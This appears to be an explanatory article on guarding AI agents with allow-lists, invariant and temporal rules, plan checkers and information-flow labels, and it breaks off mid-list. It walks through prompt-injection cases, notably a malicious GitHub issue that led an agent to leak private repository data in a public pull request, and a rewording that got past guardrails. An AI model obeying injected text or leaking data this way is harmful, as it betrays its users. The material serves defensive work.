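# Invariant and information-flow rules for AI agents as alternatives to lists of permitted actions

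## What is a list of permitted actions for an AI agent, and where does it fall short?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It requests actions from ordinary software, reads the results and continues until it has finished a task. Companies use agents to sort mail, book travel, and write and review code. Since an agent can send a message or change a file without a person typing the command, whoever deploys one needs a way to limit what it does. The most familiar way is an action allow-list, which names the actions the agent may take. Two alternatives are invariant rules, which restrict the states the whole system may reach, and information-flow rules, which restrict where data may go and what it may influence. The case for either depends on what an allow-list can and cannot stop, which depends on how an agent acts.

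### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most current agents share. The application sends the model a prompt with the user's request and a description of the available tools, which are outside functions such as one that sends an email. The model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with arguments that the model chooses. Only the application runs tools. It executes or declines the request, adds the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer.

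An office assistant might have four tools, which let it read mail, read files, search the web and send email. In a task from the same paper, the user asks it to summarise the recent mail on Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. A good run needs only two tool calls, one that fetches the mail and one that sends a message with the manager's address and the summary as its arguments.

Now suppose an outsider has also sent the user a message with an order to forward mail to an outside address. The mail tool returns this message with the others, and the model may act on it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model obeys text in the data the agent reads as if it were an instruction from the user. The outsider needs no password or access to the model. Costa and colleagues use a threat model in which the user and the agent's configuration are trustworthy, but the adversary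 can alter some of the data that tools fetch and observe the effects of some tool calls.

The weakness arises because the application turns the history into a single string, so the user's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model through one channel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the user's text. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser do the same, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. Training can lower the rate at which a model obeys injected text, but an attacker can send many emails, and repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. According to Anthropic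 figures cited in the paper, attackers targeting Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with a hundred.

### The policy engine

For this reason, many designers put the check outside the model in a policy engine, which is ordinary program code that handles each tool call before it takes effect. The engine in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* can allow the call, block it, or refer it to a person. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to the reference monitor of 1970s computer security, a component that must check every access, resist tampering, and stay small enough for people to verify.

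*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives two reasons for checking at the tool call. All of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through tool calls, and a tool call, unlike the model's reasoning, has a fixed structure of a name and typed arguments that code can compare with a rule. The rule engine's answer also stays the same however persuasive the injected text is. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, likewise explains that the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect only what the model tries to do.

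### Tool names and conditions on arguments

The simplest allow-list contains only tool names. For the Project X task, it would include the tools for reading and sending email but not those for file access or web search. GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, uses such a list for the agents it runs on customers' projects. According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide for project maintainers, whoever writes an agent workflow must declare each kind of change the agent may make, such as posting a comment or closing a bug report, and the runtime blocks any other kind. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the workflow can also cap the number of changes, for instance at three proposed code changes per run.

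The plain list leaves the Project X assistant exposed, because the task needs the email tool and so does the attacker. The refined form of the list adds conditions on the arguments. In simplified notation, the two lists for this task look like this:

```
Plain:    allow read_mail
          allow send_email

Refined:  allow read_mail   when  search = "Project X"
          allow send_email  when  to = the manager's address
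```

Under the refined list the engine blocks a message to the outsider, and the summary still reaches the manager.

Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, is a developed example of the refined form. Each of its rules has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on that tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a set, or match text against a pattern. When the model requests a call, the engine collects the rules for that tool and tries the forbid rules first. The call goes through only if no forbid rule matches it and at least one allow rule does. Otherwise the engine blocks the call and applies the fallback, usually an error message with the reason and an instruction to continue the user's task by other means.

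Someone has to write these rules, and the right ones differ from task to task. In Progent, a language model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data, and may propose changes as results come in. A second deterministic check classifies each proposed change. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing P did not already allow, and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, distinguishes the two by searching for a call that P′ allows and P does not. Narrowings take effect immediately and expansions wait for approval, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

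The paper's own example shows why a policy has to change during a task. A user tells the agent to do whatever a colleague asks in an email. The initial policy can only allow the agent to find that email. The colleague asks for a summary of the inbox to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs three more tools. Adding them expands the policy, which somebody must approve. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that recipient. Later the agent reads an email with an injected order to forward the inbox. If the policy-writing model follows that order and proposes adding the email tool, the solver flags another expansion, which the approver can refuse. The approver has to tell the legitimate request from the injected one, even though both came from emails.

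### What lists do well

One advantage of a list of permitted actions is that a person can read it and know which tools and arguments it allows, without having to understand how the model behaves. Anthropic notes that a team can keep its permission settings in version control, so that changes to them can be reviewed like changes to code. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context. Progent can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent without changes to the agent's code. It cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted prompt injections.

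Even a crude list of permitted actions helps against attacks. One defence that ships with AgentDojo asks a language model, before the run starts, which tools the task needs, and removes the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed its effect from the benchmark's published logs for 76 tasks. The defence reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of the tasks with the defence and 67.1% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of an agent's exposure to attack evidently comes from tools it doesn't need.

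Conditions on arguments are harder to get right than they look, especially for tools that accept free text. Anthropic warns that rules that match patterns in command lines are fragile. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code, fails to block the same command when an option comes between the two words. A rule that permits downloads from GitHub over one web protocol is too strict if the same address should also be allowed over another. Where a restriction has to hold, Anthropic advises users to add a sandbox, which limits file and network access regardless of the command's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about Progent, whose guarantees are only as good as its policies, which people write and sometimes get wrong.

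Better-written rules would repair those faults. They would not repair the next one.

### A leak made of permitted calls

A GitHub project is stored in a repository, which its owner can make public or private. Anyone can post an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated an attack on agents that reach GitHub through its official MCP server, a connector that offers GitHub's functions to an agent as tools. The security company set up a user with one public repository and several private ones, and posted an issue containing an injection on the public one. When the user asked the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues there, the agent made three kinds of call.

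| Tool call | Why an allow-list permits it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | The user asked for this | The attacker's text enters the agent's context |
| Read the private repositories | They belong to the user, whose access the agent shares | Private data joins the attacker's text |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | Proposing changes is part of a coding agent's job | Anyone can read the private data |

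The pull request disclosed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to another continent. Every tool worked as intended. Invariant Labs stress that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching it. The application, Claude Desktop, asks the user to confirm each call by default, and a user who read the last request closely might have caught the leak. But Invariant Labs observe that many users have by then chosen "Always Allow" and stopped checking the requests.

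The harm comes from data passing from the second call to the third. A list permits or blocks a call based on its tool and arguments, but the agent also uses the same tool to open harmless pull requests in the same repository. Only the text differs, and it is harmful because of where it came from. A sentence about someone's salary is the same string whether the agent copied it from a public web page or a private file. The engine could search outgoing text for suspicious patterns, and GitHub's own pipeline does remove web addresses and secrets such as access tokens, but no one would think to write a pattern that matches a plan to move abroad.

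Progent's policy can change as the agent works. After the agent had read a private repository, the policy-writing model could propose withdrawing permission for public posts, and the change would take effect at once because it narrows permissions. But nothing in the mechanism ensures that the model would propose it. The deterministic part of the system guarantees that permissions do not grow without approval, but in the GitHub case they never had to grow.

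In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short commentary on the attack, Simon Willison calls the combination behind it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops this particular leak. An allow-list can do so only by blocking a tool, or a range of its arguments, for the whole run.

The same thing happened a year later on a system that had an allow-list. Levi's *GitLost*, published in July 2026 by the security company Noma, describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the service with the declared outputs. The workflow could read issues, read other repositories in the same organisation and post comments. An outsider's issue, disguised as a request from a sales executive, led the agent to fetch a file from a private repository and post its contents publicly with the comment tool, which was on the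 list. GitHub had further guardrails against such leaks, but Levi got past them by rewording the request. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a warning in the documentation because the flaw had no fix in code, and that GitHub had not added the warning.

GitHub's engineers had foreseen this type of attack. In their March 2026 description of the system, they assumed that an agent would "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions" and announced further controls based on whether a repository is public or private. The service became generally available in November 2026 with read-only access as the default. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the service's protections do not cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs, so much of the security still depends on how each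 customer configures it.

Even a permitted action as innocuous as uploading an image can expose internal data with no attacker involved. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 publicly visible internal images from over 300 organisations. Coding agents had relied on public workarounds for sharing screenshots.

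### Why a tighter list blocks legitimate work

Shortening the list in response to the GitHub case would take away something the user wanted. Without the tools that write to public repositories, the agent can no longer answer bug reports or propose fixes, which is why many projects would use it. Without access to private repositories, it is useless for private code. A condition on the repository argument looks more promising, but its effect depends on which repositories it allows. One of GitHub's sample configurations limits reading to a single organisation's repositories, which would not have stopped Levi's attack because the public and private repositories belonged to the same organisation. Invariant Labs find GitHub's access tokens too rigid for this purpose because they limit what an agent can reach but often also prevent it from doing useful work.

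Another option is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. GitHub offers a filter that removes issues and comments by authors below a chosen level of trust, and it applies by default on public repositories. But an agent that sorts incoming bug reports has to read what newcomers write, so GitHub's own sorting workflow lowers the threshold to include their text.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy made for one task is too narrow for any other, and that widening it to cover every task makes it too broad to stop attacks. The natural solution is to make a new list for each task, but the evidence is mixed on how much this reduces task completion. *NOMOS* (2026) ran separate trials of the tool filter that had not reduced task completion in the AgentDojo logs. With the filter, the agent completed 28 of 48 attack-free runs, down from 38 with no defence, because it had removed tools that the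 tasks turned out to need, and 11.8% of attacks still succeeded. Forty-eight runs is a small sample, and the result surely depends on which model picks the tools. In both sets of results, though, some attacks got through even a list cut to fit the task, since the task and the attack can call for the same tool.

Checking each call's arguments as well as the tool's name narrows that gap. In the same trials, a gate that judged each call separately stopped every attack but reduced task completion by 8.3 percentage points. Such checks help when the attacker wants a recipient or an amount of money different from the one the user intended, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the privileges the task requires. In the Project X example, the refined list fixes the recipient but leaves the body of the message free, because nobody can write the summary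 in advance. If the agent includes a confidential note from the personnel department in that summary, the engine sends it on to the manager.

The list falls short in these cases because it doesn't take the whole run into account, which two other kinds of rule can do. The first kind applies to states and sequences of steps. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches, for example that no session has accessed more than one repository. Invariant Labs propose a rule like this, which compares each repository call with the earlier ones. The second kind applies to data flows. The system labels data with who may read it and who could have influenced it, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each call. In the GitHub case, it would refuse a public post from an agent that had taken in both a stranger's text and private files. Under either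 kind of rule, the agent can keep all its tools, and whether a call is allowed depends on what happened earlier in the run.

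## What can rules about states and sequences of steps express?

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds under an allow-list that permits up to $200 per call. A customer who talks the agent into three refunds of $200 receives $600, because each call is within the limit. The shop wants to limit the total, and a rule that total refunds may never exceed $500 would do so by blocking the third refund.

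The second rule is about states. A state is the value, at one moment, of everything a rule may refer to, such as account balances, files and messages already sent. A run is the sequence of states the system passes through as the agent and others act on it. An invariant must hold in every state of every run.

### From an invariant to a check on each call

The policy engine can't wait to see whether a call breaks the invariant, since by then the money has gone. It has to work out the result beforehand. For this it needs a model of each tool, which describes the states that a call can produce from a given starting state. The engine then applies one test to every call, where I is the invariant:

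```
allow action a in state s
only if I(s′) holds for every state s′ that a can produce from s
```

If the invariant I holds at the start, and only permitted calls change the state, then I holds throughout the run. In the refund example, let r be the total refunded so far, so the invariant is r ≤ 500. A refund of x dollars changes r to r + x, so the test for the refund tool becomes r + x ≤ 500.

| Refund requested | Total before | Total after | Limit of $200 per call | Cap of $500 in total |
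|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | allows | allows |
| $200 | $200 | $400 | allows | allows |
| $200 | $400 | $600 | allows | blocks |

The cap would still allow a last refund of $100. It would also have allowed a single $450 refund at the start, which the per-call limit blocks.

So the engine checks an invariant call by call, as it does an allow-list, but it derives the condition for each tool from the invariant and the tool's model, so nobody has to write one. The largest amount it allows changes as the total grows. If the shop later adds a tool that issues store credit, the existing invariant covers it as long as the tool's model adds the credit to r. The cap won't limit store credit if the model omits that effect.

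Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, build a system on this derivation, which computer scientists call the weakest precondition. Their test covers the states during a call as well as the one at its end, and it must pass for every state compatible with what the agent can observe. Uncertain effects therefore make the test stricter. If a refund could also cost the shop a fee of up to f dollars that counts towards the cap, the condition would become r + x + f ≤ 500.

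In the main example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros in total, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Single payments have no limit of their own, so the agent can divide the budget in any way. If an injected message leads the agent to try to send the passport to another address, the system rejects the call without having to recognise the message as an attack. The test derived from a rule about who may receive which document only checks whether that document and recipient are on an approved list, so in this very simple case the invariant produces an allow-list entry.

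Ciliberto and colleagues also require the agent to attach a machine-checkable proof that the call passes the test. Without a proof, an engine can enforce only conditions it can compute when the call is made. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the harder task is left to the agent. The refund cap needs only an addition and a comparison, so an ordinary engine can enforce it. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed conditions hold at every instant, even if the agent is malicious, assuming that each model includes every state a call can reach.

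### Rules about order and history

Many rules concern the order of steps, such as requiring approval before deletion. They fit the same scheme if the state includes a record of the past. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a classic example, a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor, the component that watches the program's steps, needs only two internal states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, where it accepts any step except sending. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the rule works only if the definition of sending includes them all.

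The one-repository rule that Invariant Labs proposed for GitHub agents works similarly, except that the state includes the set of repositories accessed so far. In the GitHub attack, the engine would have stopped the agent when it tried to access a private repository after the public one, before it had any private data to leak. However, the rule also blocks legitimate tasks that span two repositories in one session.

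Researchers mostly write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), where G means "in every state". The formula forbids access to data in any state where the agent is not authenticated. However, simple temporal logics handle only true and false values and cannot add up numbers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes this point about error rates over a period of time, and it also applies to the refund cap. To enforce the cap, the engine needs either a counter in the state or a richer logic with sums.

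Real rules often combine order with facts about the data. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that must confirm a user's identity before it opens an order. The rule requires an earlier identity lookup that succeeded and returned the owner of that order. Another rule restricts refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. To apply it, the engine has to query the shop's records, since the original payment method may not appear anywhere in the run so far. The paper's formula for this rule is slightly looser than the written policy, because it accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and does not itself check that the card already exists.

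On simulated retail and airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without enforcement and in all cases with it. The 100% is by design, because the engine blocks every call that would break a rule. The rise in the share of tasks completed within the rules, from 71.8% to 75.2%, is more informative. When the engine blocks a call, the model has to generate another, which evidently helped it more often than it hindered it in this test.

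In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare sequence rules directly with allow-lists. A language model uses the user's request to write a policy for each task, in a notation based on regular expressions (patterns for sequences). For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, then permits a payment to Acme for the amount it read, which a list written in advance could not include.

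To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83–87% for a list of tool names generated for each task. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of much longer tasks, they chose attacks that use tools the task needs. The policies ruled out 64.6% of these 212 attacks, and the lists ruled out 32.4%. Part of the policies' advantage must come from conditions on arguments, which the lists lacked, so the figures overstate what order and history contribute on their own.

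A history rule also depends on what the system records. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed stored AgentDojo runs against five general rules, each requiring approval or consent before some type of risky action. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 runs with no attack. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. The stored runs contain no approvals, so every risky action looked unapproved, and a list of risky words would have flagged the same runs.

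Kekatos and colleagues found that rules discriminated better when they used the data in the run, for example by checking where a payee came from. But attackers can write into that data, and one planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in 94–99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. This evasion stopped working once the check accepted a payee only from the specific lookup that should have produced it.

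### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

All the rules so far forbid something. Others require something, such as a rule that every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one. The difference matters because it determines what a policy engine can enforce. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give the standard definitions:

- A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Once refunds have passed $500, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.
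- A rule is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still come.

Every invariant is a safety property, because a run that reaches a bad state has broken the invariant whatever happens next. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. The proof relies on three limits of such a monitor. First, it observes only the current run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares several possible runs, as some information-flow rules do. Second, it cannot observe future steps. Suppose every refund must have a matching entry in the accounts, and the agent pays the refund before making the entry. The run might end between the two steps, leaving the rule broken, so the monitor must stop the refund even though the next step would have corrected the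 violation. Third, it must act after a finite number of steps, so every violation must be detectable by some definite point. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

Halting a run can never break a safety property, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Schneider illustrates this with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. Similarly, Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien does not intervene when an injection leads an AI agent to abandon its task, because the agent makes no forbidden call.

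Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce more rules if it may also hold back actions and insert its own. They call the formal model of such a monitor an edit automaton. In the accounting example, it would hold back the refund, tell the agent it had gone through, and release both steps once the agent had made the entry. Database transactions work on the same principle. The monitor can also enforce the rule that any run with at least one action must eventually include an audit, by holding back every action until the audit occurs. If all runs end, as most agent tasks do, this kind of monitor can in theory enforce any rule that a program can check and that an empty run satisfies.

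In practice, many actions can't be held back while the monitor pretends they have happened. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to have sent it. This is a serious restriction for agents, which usually choose the next step after reading the result of the last one. Systems that run indefinitely add a theoretical obstacle. If a help desk must close every ticket it opens, but always opens a new one before closing the previous one, some ticket is always open. The monitor then never reaches a point at which it can safely release the actions it has held back.

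Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure by refusing them. But if a rule requires delivery within three time units of a request, the violation occurs when the clock ticks, and the monitor can't stop the clock. The paper shows that a rule is enforceable by halting only if each violation is completed by an action the monitor can prevent.

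For an AI agent, tool calls belong to the first group, while incoming mail, price changes and other people's edits usually belong to the second. A system can allow for events in the second group by acting early. For example, the contracts described by Ciliberto and colleagues have deadlines, and the system ends a contract and refunds the client if waiting longer might leave too little time to close it properly.

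### CaMeLoT: checking a plan before any tool runs

A monitor has no information about an agent's future steps, because the agent decides each step as it goes. If the agent first commits to a plan, a checker can examine everything the plan might do. Schneider's theorem does not apply to such checkers, which analyse a program before it runs.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add such a checker to CaMeL, a design in which a model writes its whole plan as a short program before it reads any untrusted data. Two rules from a security operations centre, where analysts deal with alerts about possible intrusions, show what they wanted to express. An incident ticket, once opened, must eventually be closed or passed on to the response team. And isolating a computer from the network requires approval. The first is a liveness property and the second a safety property. In slightly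 simplified notation, they look like this:

```
AG( create_ticket  ⇒  AF( resolve_incident or escalate ) )
AG( isolate_host   ⇒  approval_requested )
```

AG means "in every state on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path".

CaMeLoT first translates the plan into a finite-state model. Each state represents a point in the program, and each transition is a possible next step. At an "if", the model branches both ways. At a loop, it can repeat or exit, so the number of states stays finite however many times the real loop would run. CaMeLoT labels each state with the tool called there, the tools called earlier on the path, and whether each argument came from a trusted source. It then passes the model and the rules to nuXmv, an existing program that checks every path against every rule.

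If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a counterexample, a path through the plan that breaks the rule. For a plan that isolates a computer without approval, the path would lead from the first step to the isolation with no request for approval along the way. CaMeLoT explains this path in ordinary language and asks the model to repair the plan. The cycle repeats until the plan passes or reaches the repair limit. All of this happens before any tool runs. With only a run-time check, the agent might carry out a long and expensive analysis of the alert before finding at the last step that it may not isolate the machine.

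Passing the check guarantees less than the English rules suggest. The approval formula checks that the plan calls the tool that requests approval, but the safe plan in the paper then isolates the machine without checking whether approval was granted. Either the tool or a run-time check has to ensure that it was. Likewise, the ticket rule guarantees that every path in the plan reaches a step that closes or escalates the ticket, but if CaMeL's own run-time checks halt the plan partway, the ticket stays open.

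In the first of three experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce CaMeL's 28 run-time policies for AgentDojo as rules about plans, and fully succeeded for 22. Most of the rest depend on facts that only become available during the run, such as who can read a shared file. They then ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the benchmark's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, without any attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. In the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeL alone blocked nine and CaMeLoT alone blocked seven. Since there were no attacks, all these blocks stopped legitimate work, including CaMeLoT's 24. They had switched off the repair of rule violations for this test, so in normal use some of those tasks would probably have been allowed on a second attempt.

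The second experiment used the security operations centre. It had one safe plan, seven rules, and seven unsafe versions of the plan that each broke a rule, for example by leaving a ticket open or isolating a machine before confirming that it was the right one. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that involved untrusted data, which was expected because the rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express. In four further tests, the model wrote the plans itself from requests designed to produce bad ones, such as one in which a user who was short of time told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught the violation in all four tests, and CaMeL caught none.

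Rules fixed in advance cannot guarantee that a plan does what a particular user asked for, so in the third experiment a language model extracted requirements from the user's request, such as "this tool must run" or "this tool may run only after that one". The model expressed each requirement in one of a fixed set of forms, which ordinary code translated into temporal logic. For 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the model identified exactly the state-changing tools that the task required. On 20 further cases with hand-written plans, the extracted rules blocked all 20 bad plans and passed all 20 good ones. The fixed forms were useful because models made errors when they wrote the logic directly. The weakest of the four models produced 182 usable formulas out of 655, and the best made one mistake in 494.

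CaMeLoT's false alarms come from simplifications in its model of a plan. The model ignores the conditions on branches and loops and treats each as a free choice. Suppose a plan has two separate steps, "if the machine is important, request approval" and "if the machine is important, isolate it". The real program always requests approval before isolating, but the model includes a path that skips the first step and takes the second, so the checker reports a violation that cannot happen. Loops cause similar false alarms because the model allows numbers of repetitions that the real data would rule out. CaMeLoT also treats a value as untrusted whenever its source is uncertain at planning time. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a false alarm is a minor problem because it often takes only one round of repair to resolve. That is reasonable if the agent can write the plan another way, but a task that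 depends on a value of uncertain origin may have no acceptable plan.

### AgentSpec: responding during the run

Most agents don't write a complete plan first, so their rules have to be applied during the run. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. The trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change of state, or the end of the task. For example, one rule triggers on a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, asks the user to confirm. Rules can also stop the agent, have the model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action.

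In tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec rules prevented every hazardous task, but the robot also completed fewer safe tasks (54.26%, down from 58.62%). Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test set, so the result is better evidence of what the language can express than of how well its rules work on unfamiliar hazards. Kamath and colleagues later tested AgentSpec with open-weight models on their customer-service tasks. It raised compliance from 37.79% to 82.27%, and they attribute part of the remaining gap to rules that need access to the tools' records, which AgentSpec's language does not cover.

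The predefined action gives AgentSpec some of the power of an edit automaton. To enforce the ticket rule, AgentSpec could check for open tickets at the end of the task and escalate them itself. CaMeLoT would have rejected the plan at the outset. AgentSpec needs no plan, but its rule takes effect only if the agent reaches the end of the task, so the ticket stays open if the agent hangs or crashes first.

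## How do labels on data become rules for actions?

The one-repository rule stops the GitHub leak by keeping the agent out of a second repository, whatever the task. But the user only cares that text from a private repository does not end up where strangers can read it. Information-flow control enforces this directly through labels. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who could have written or altered it.

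### How labels combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most access controls of the time governed whether a program could open a file but not where the contents went afterwards. Her model separates the right to read information from the right to pass it on. It consists of a set of labels, an ordering on them, and an operation called the join. In the usual notation, A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and the join A ⊔ B is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B.

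Denning derived the properties of the ordering and the join from the need for consistency:

- If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C, because a program could take the two steps one after the other.
- Data labelled A may flow to A ⊔ B, because otherwise an input could not flow into its own result.
- If A and B may each flow to C, then A ⊔ B may too, because a program could copy both inputs to C and combine them there.

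The last two conditions make the join the least upper bound of its inputs: it is at least as restrictive as each of them and no more restrictive than necessary. Labels with such an ordering form a lattice. If each step respects the ordering, any sequence of steps does too, so an engine can check tool calls one at a time.

The simplest confidentiality lattice has two labels, with public ⊑ private, so a text based on one public and one private document is private. Denning also describes a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where a text based on medical and financial records may flow only to places cleared for both. For agents, Costa and colleagues label data with the set of people permitted to read it. Someone may read a derived text only if they may read all its sources, so the join of the sources' labels is the intersection of their sets. If A, B and C may read one document,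 and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

Data needs a separate label for integrity, because one security level cannot express both who may read the data and who may change it. Biba's integrity model starts from the example of a database of transport routes. Many everyday programs need to read the database, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. The model was published in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force.

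In the simplest integrity lattice, trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted place but not the other way round, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A finer version labels data with the set of people who could have written it. The join of two labels is then their union, since anyone who could have altered one of the sources could have influenced the result. Each piece of data carries both an integrity label and a confidentiality label, so with two values for each there are four combinations, from trusted and public to untrusted and private.

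### A leak with no attacker

Microsoft illustrates reader sets with an ordinary office situation. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered mail in the inbox. A message from Priya contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. The agent reads both messages and drafts a reply to Marco. Only people who may read both messages may read the draft:

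```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

Marco is not in this set, so the engine will not send the reply unless a person reviews it. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, its readers would have been Alex, Priya and Marco. The intersection would then have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied to Marco without review.

An allow-list would have permitted the reply, because answering mail is the agent's task. A filter for injected instructions would also have let Marco's message through, because it only needs to contain a friendly question.

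The label is also imprecise, because the engine does not check the draft's content. A reply to Marco that only confirms a lunch date would have the same label, {Alex}. So would a reply to Priya about her own figures, because Priya may not read Marco's message. If the agent had handled each message in a separate conversation, it could have sent both replies without review.

### The labelled agent loop

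Any such system has to decide how to label what the model writes. It is hard to tell which parts of its input a model used for a given sentence, although researchers are working on finer tracking. Costa and colleagues take the cautious approach in the basic version of their system, FIDES, and give everything the model produces the label of the whole conversation. Passing labels from inputs to everything computed from them is known as taint tracking. Their labelled agent loop works like this:

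1. The conversation begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request, which are normally trusted and public.
2. The program sends the conversation to the model. The response receives the conversation's label.
3. If the response is a tool call, the tool name and every argument receive that label too. The policy engine checks the labels against the policy and blocks the call if it fails.
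4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result receives the join of the labels on the call, on the arguments and on all the data the tool read.
5. The program adds the result to the conversation, whose new label is the join of its old label and the result's. The loop then returns to step 2.

Anything the tool writes receives the same label as its result. If the agent saves a summary of private mail in a file and opens the file later, the summary still has its label. Otherwise, an agent could remove a label by saving and reloading the data. The program stores the labels separately from the text, so nothing an attacker writes in an email can change them. The default in the first step leaves a gap, because a password the user pastes into the request counts as public unless someone gives it a stricter label.

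The loop produces the following labels when applied to the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. They follow the scheme that Microsoft and GitHub added to GitHub's connector, which labels content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private.

| Step | Label of the source | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User asks about open issues | trusted, public | trusted, public |
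| Agent reads the public issues | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| Agent reads the private repositories | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| Agent requests a public pull request | – | the engine checks the call |

By the last step, the conversation's label records that a stranger's text and private data have met.

### Two basic policies

Labels don't block anything until a policy refers to them. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

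- **Trusted action:** a consequential tool call may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
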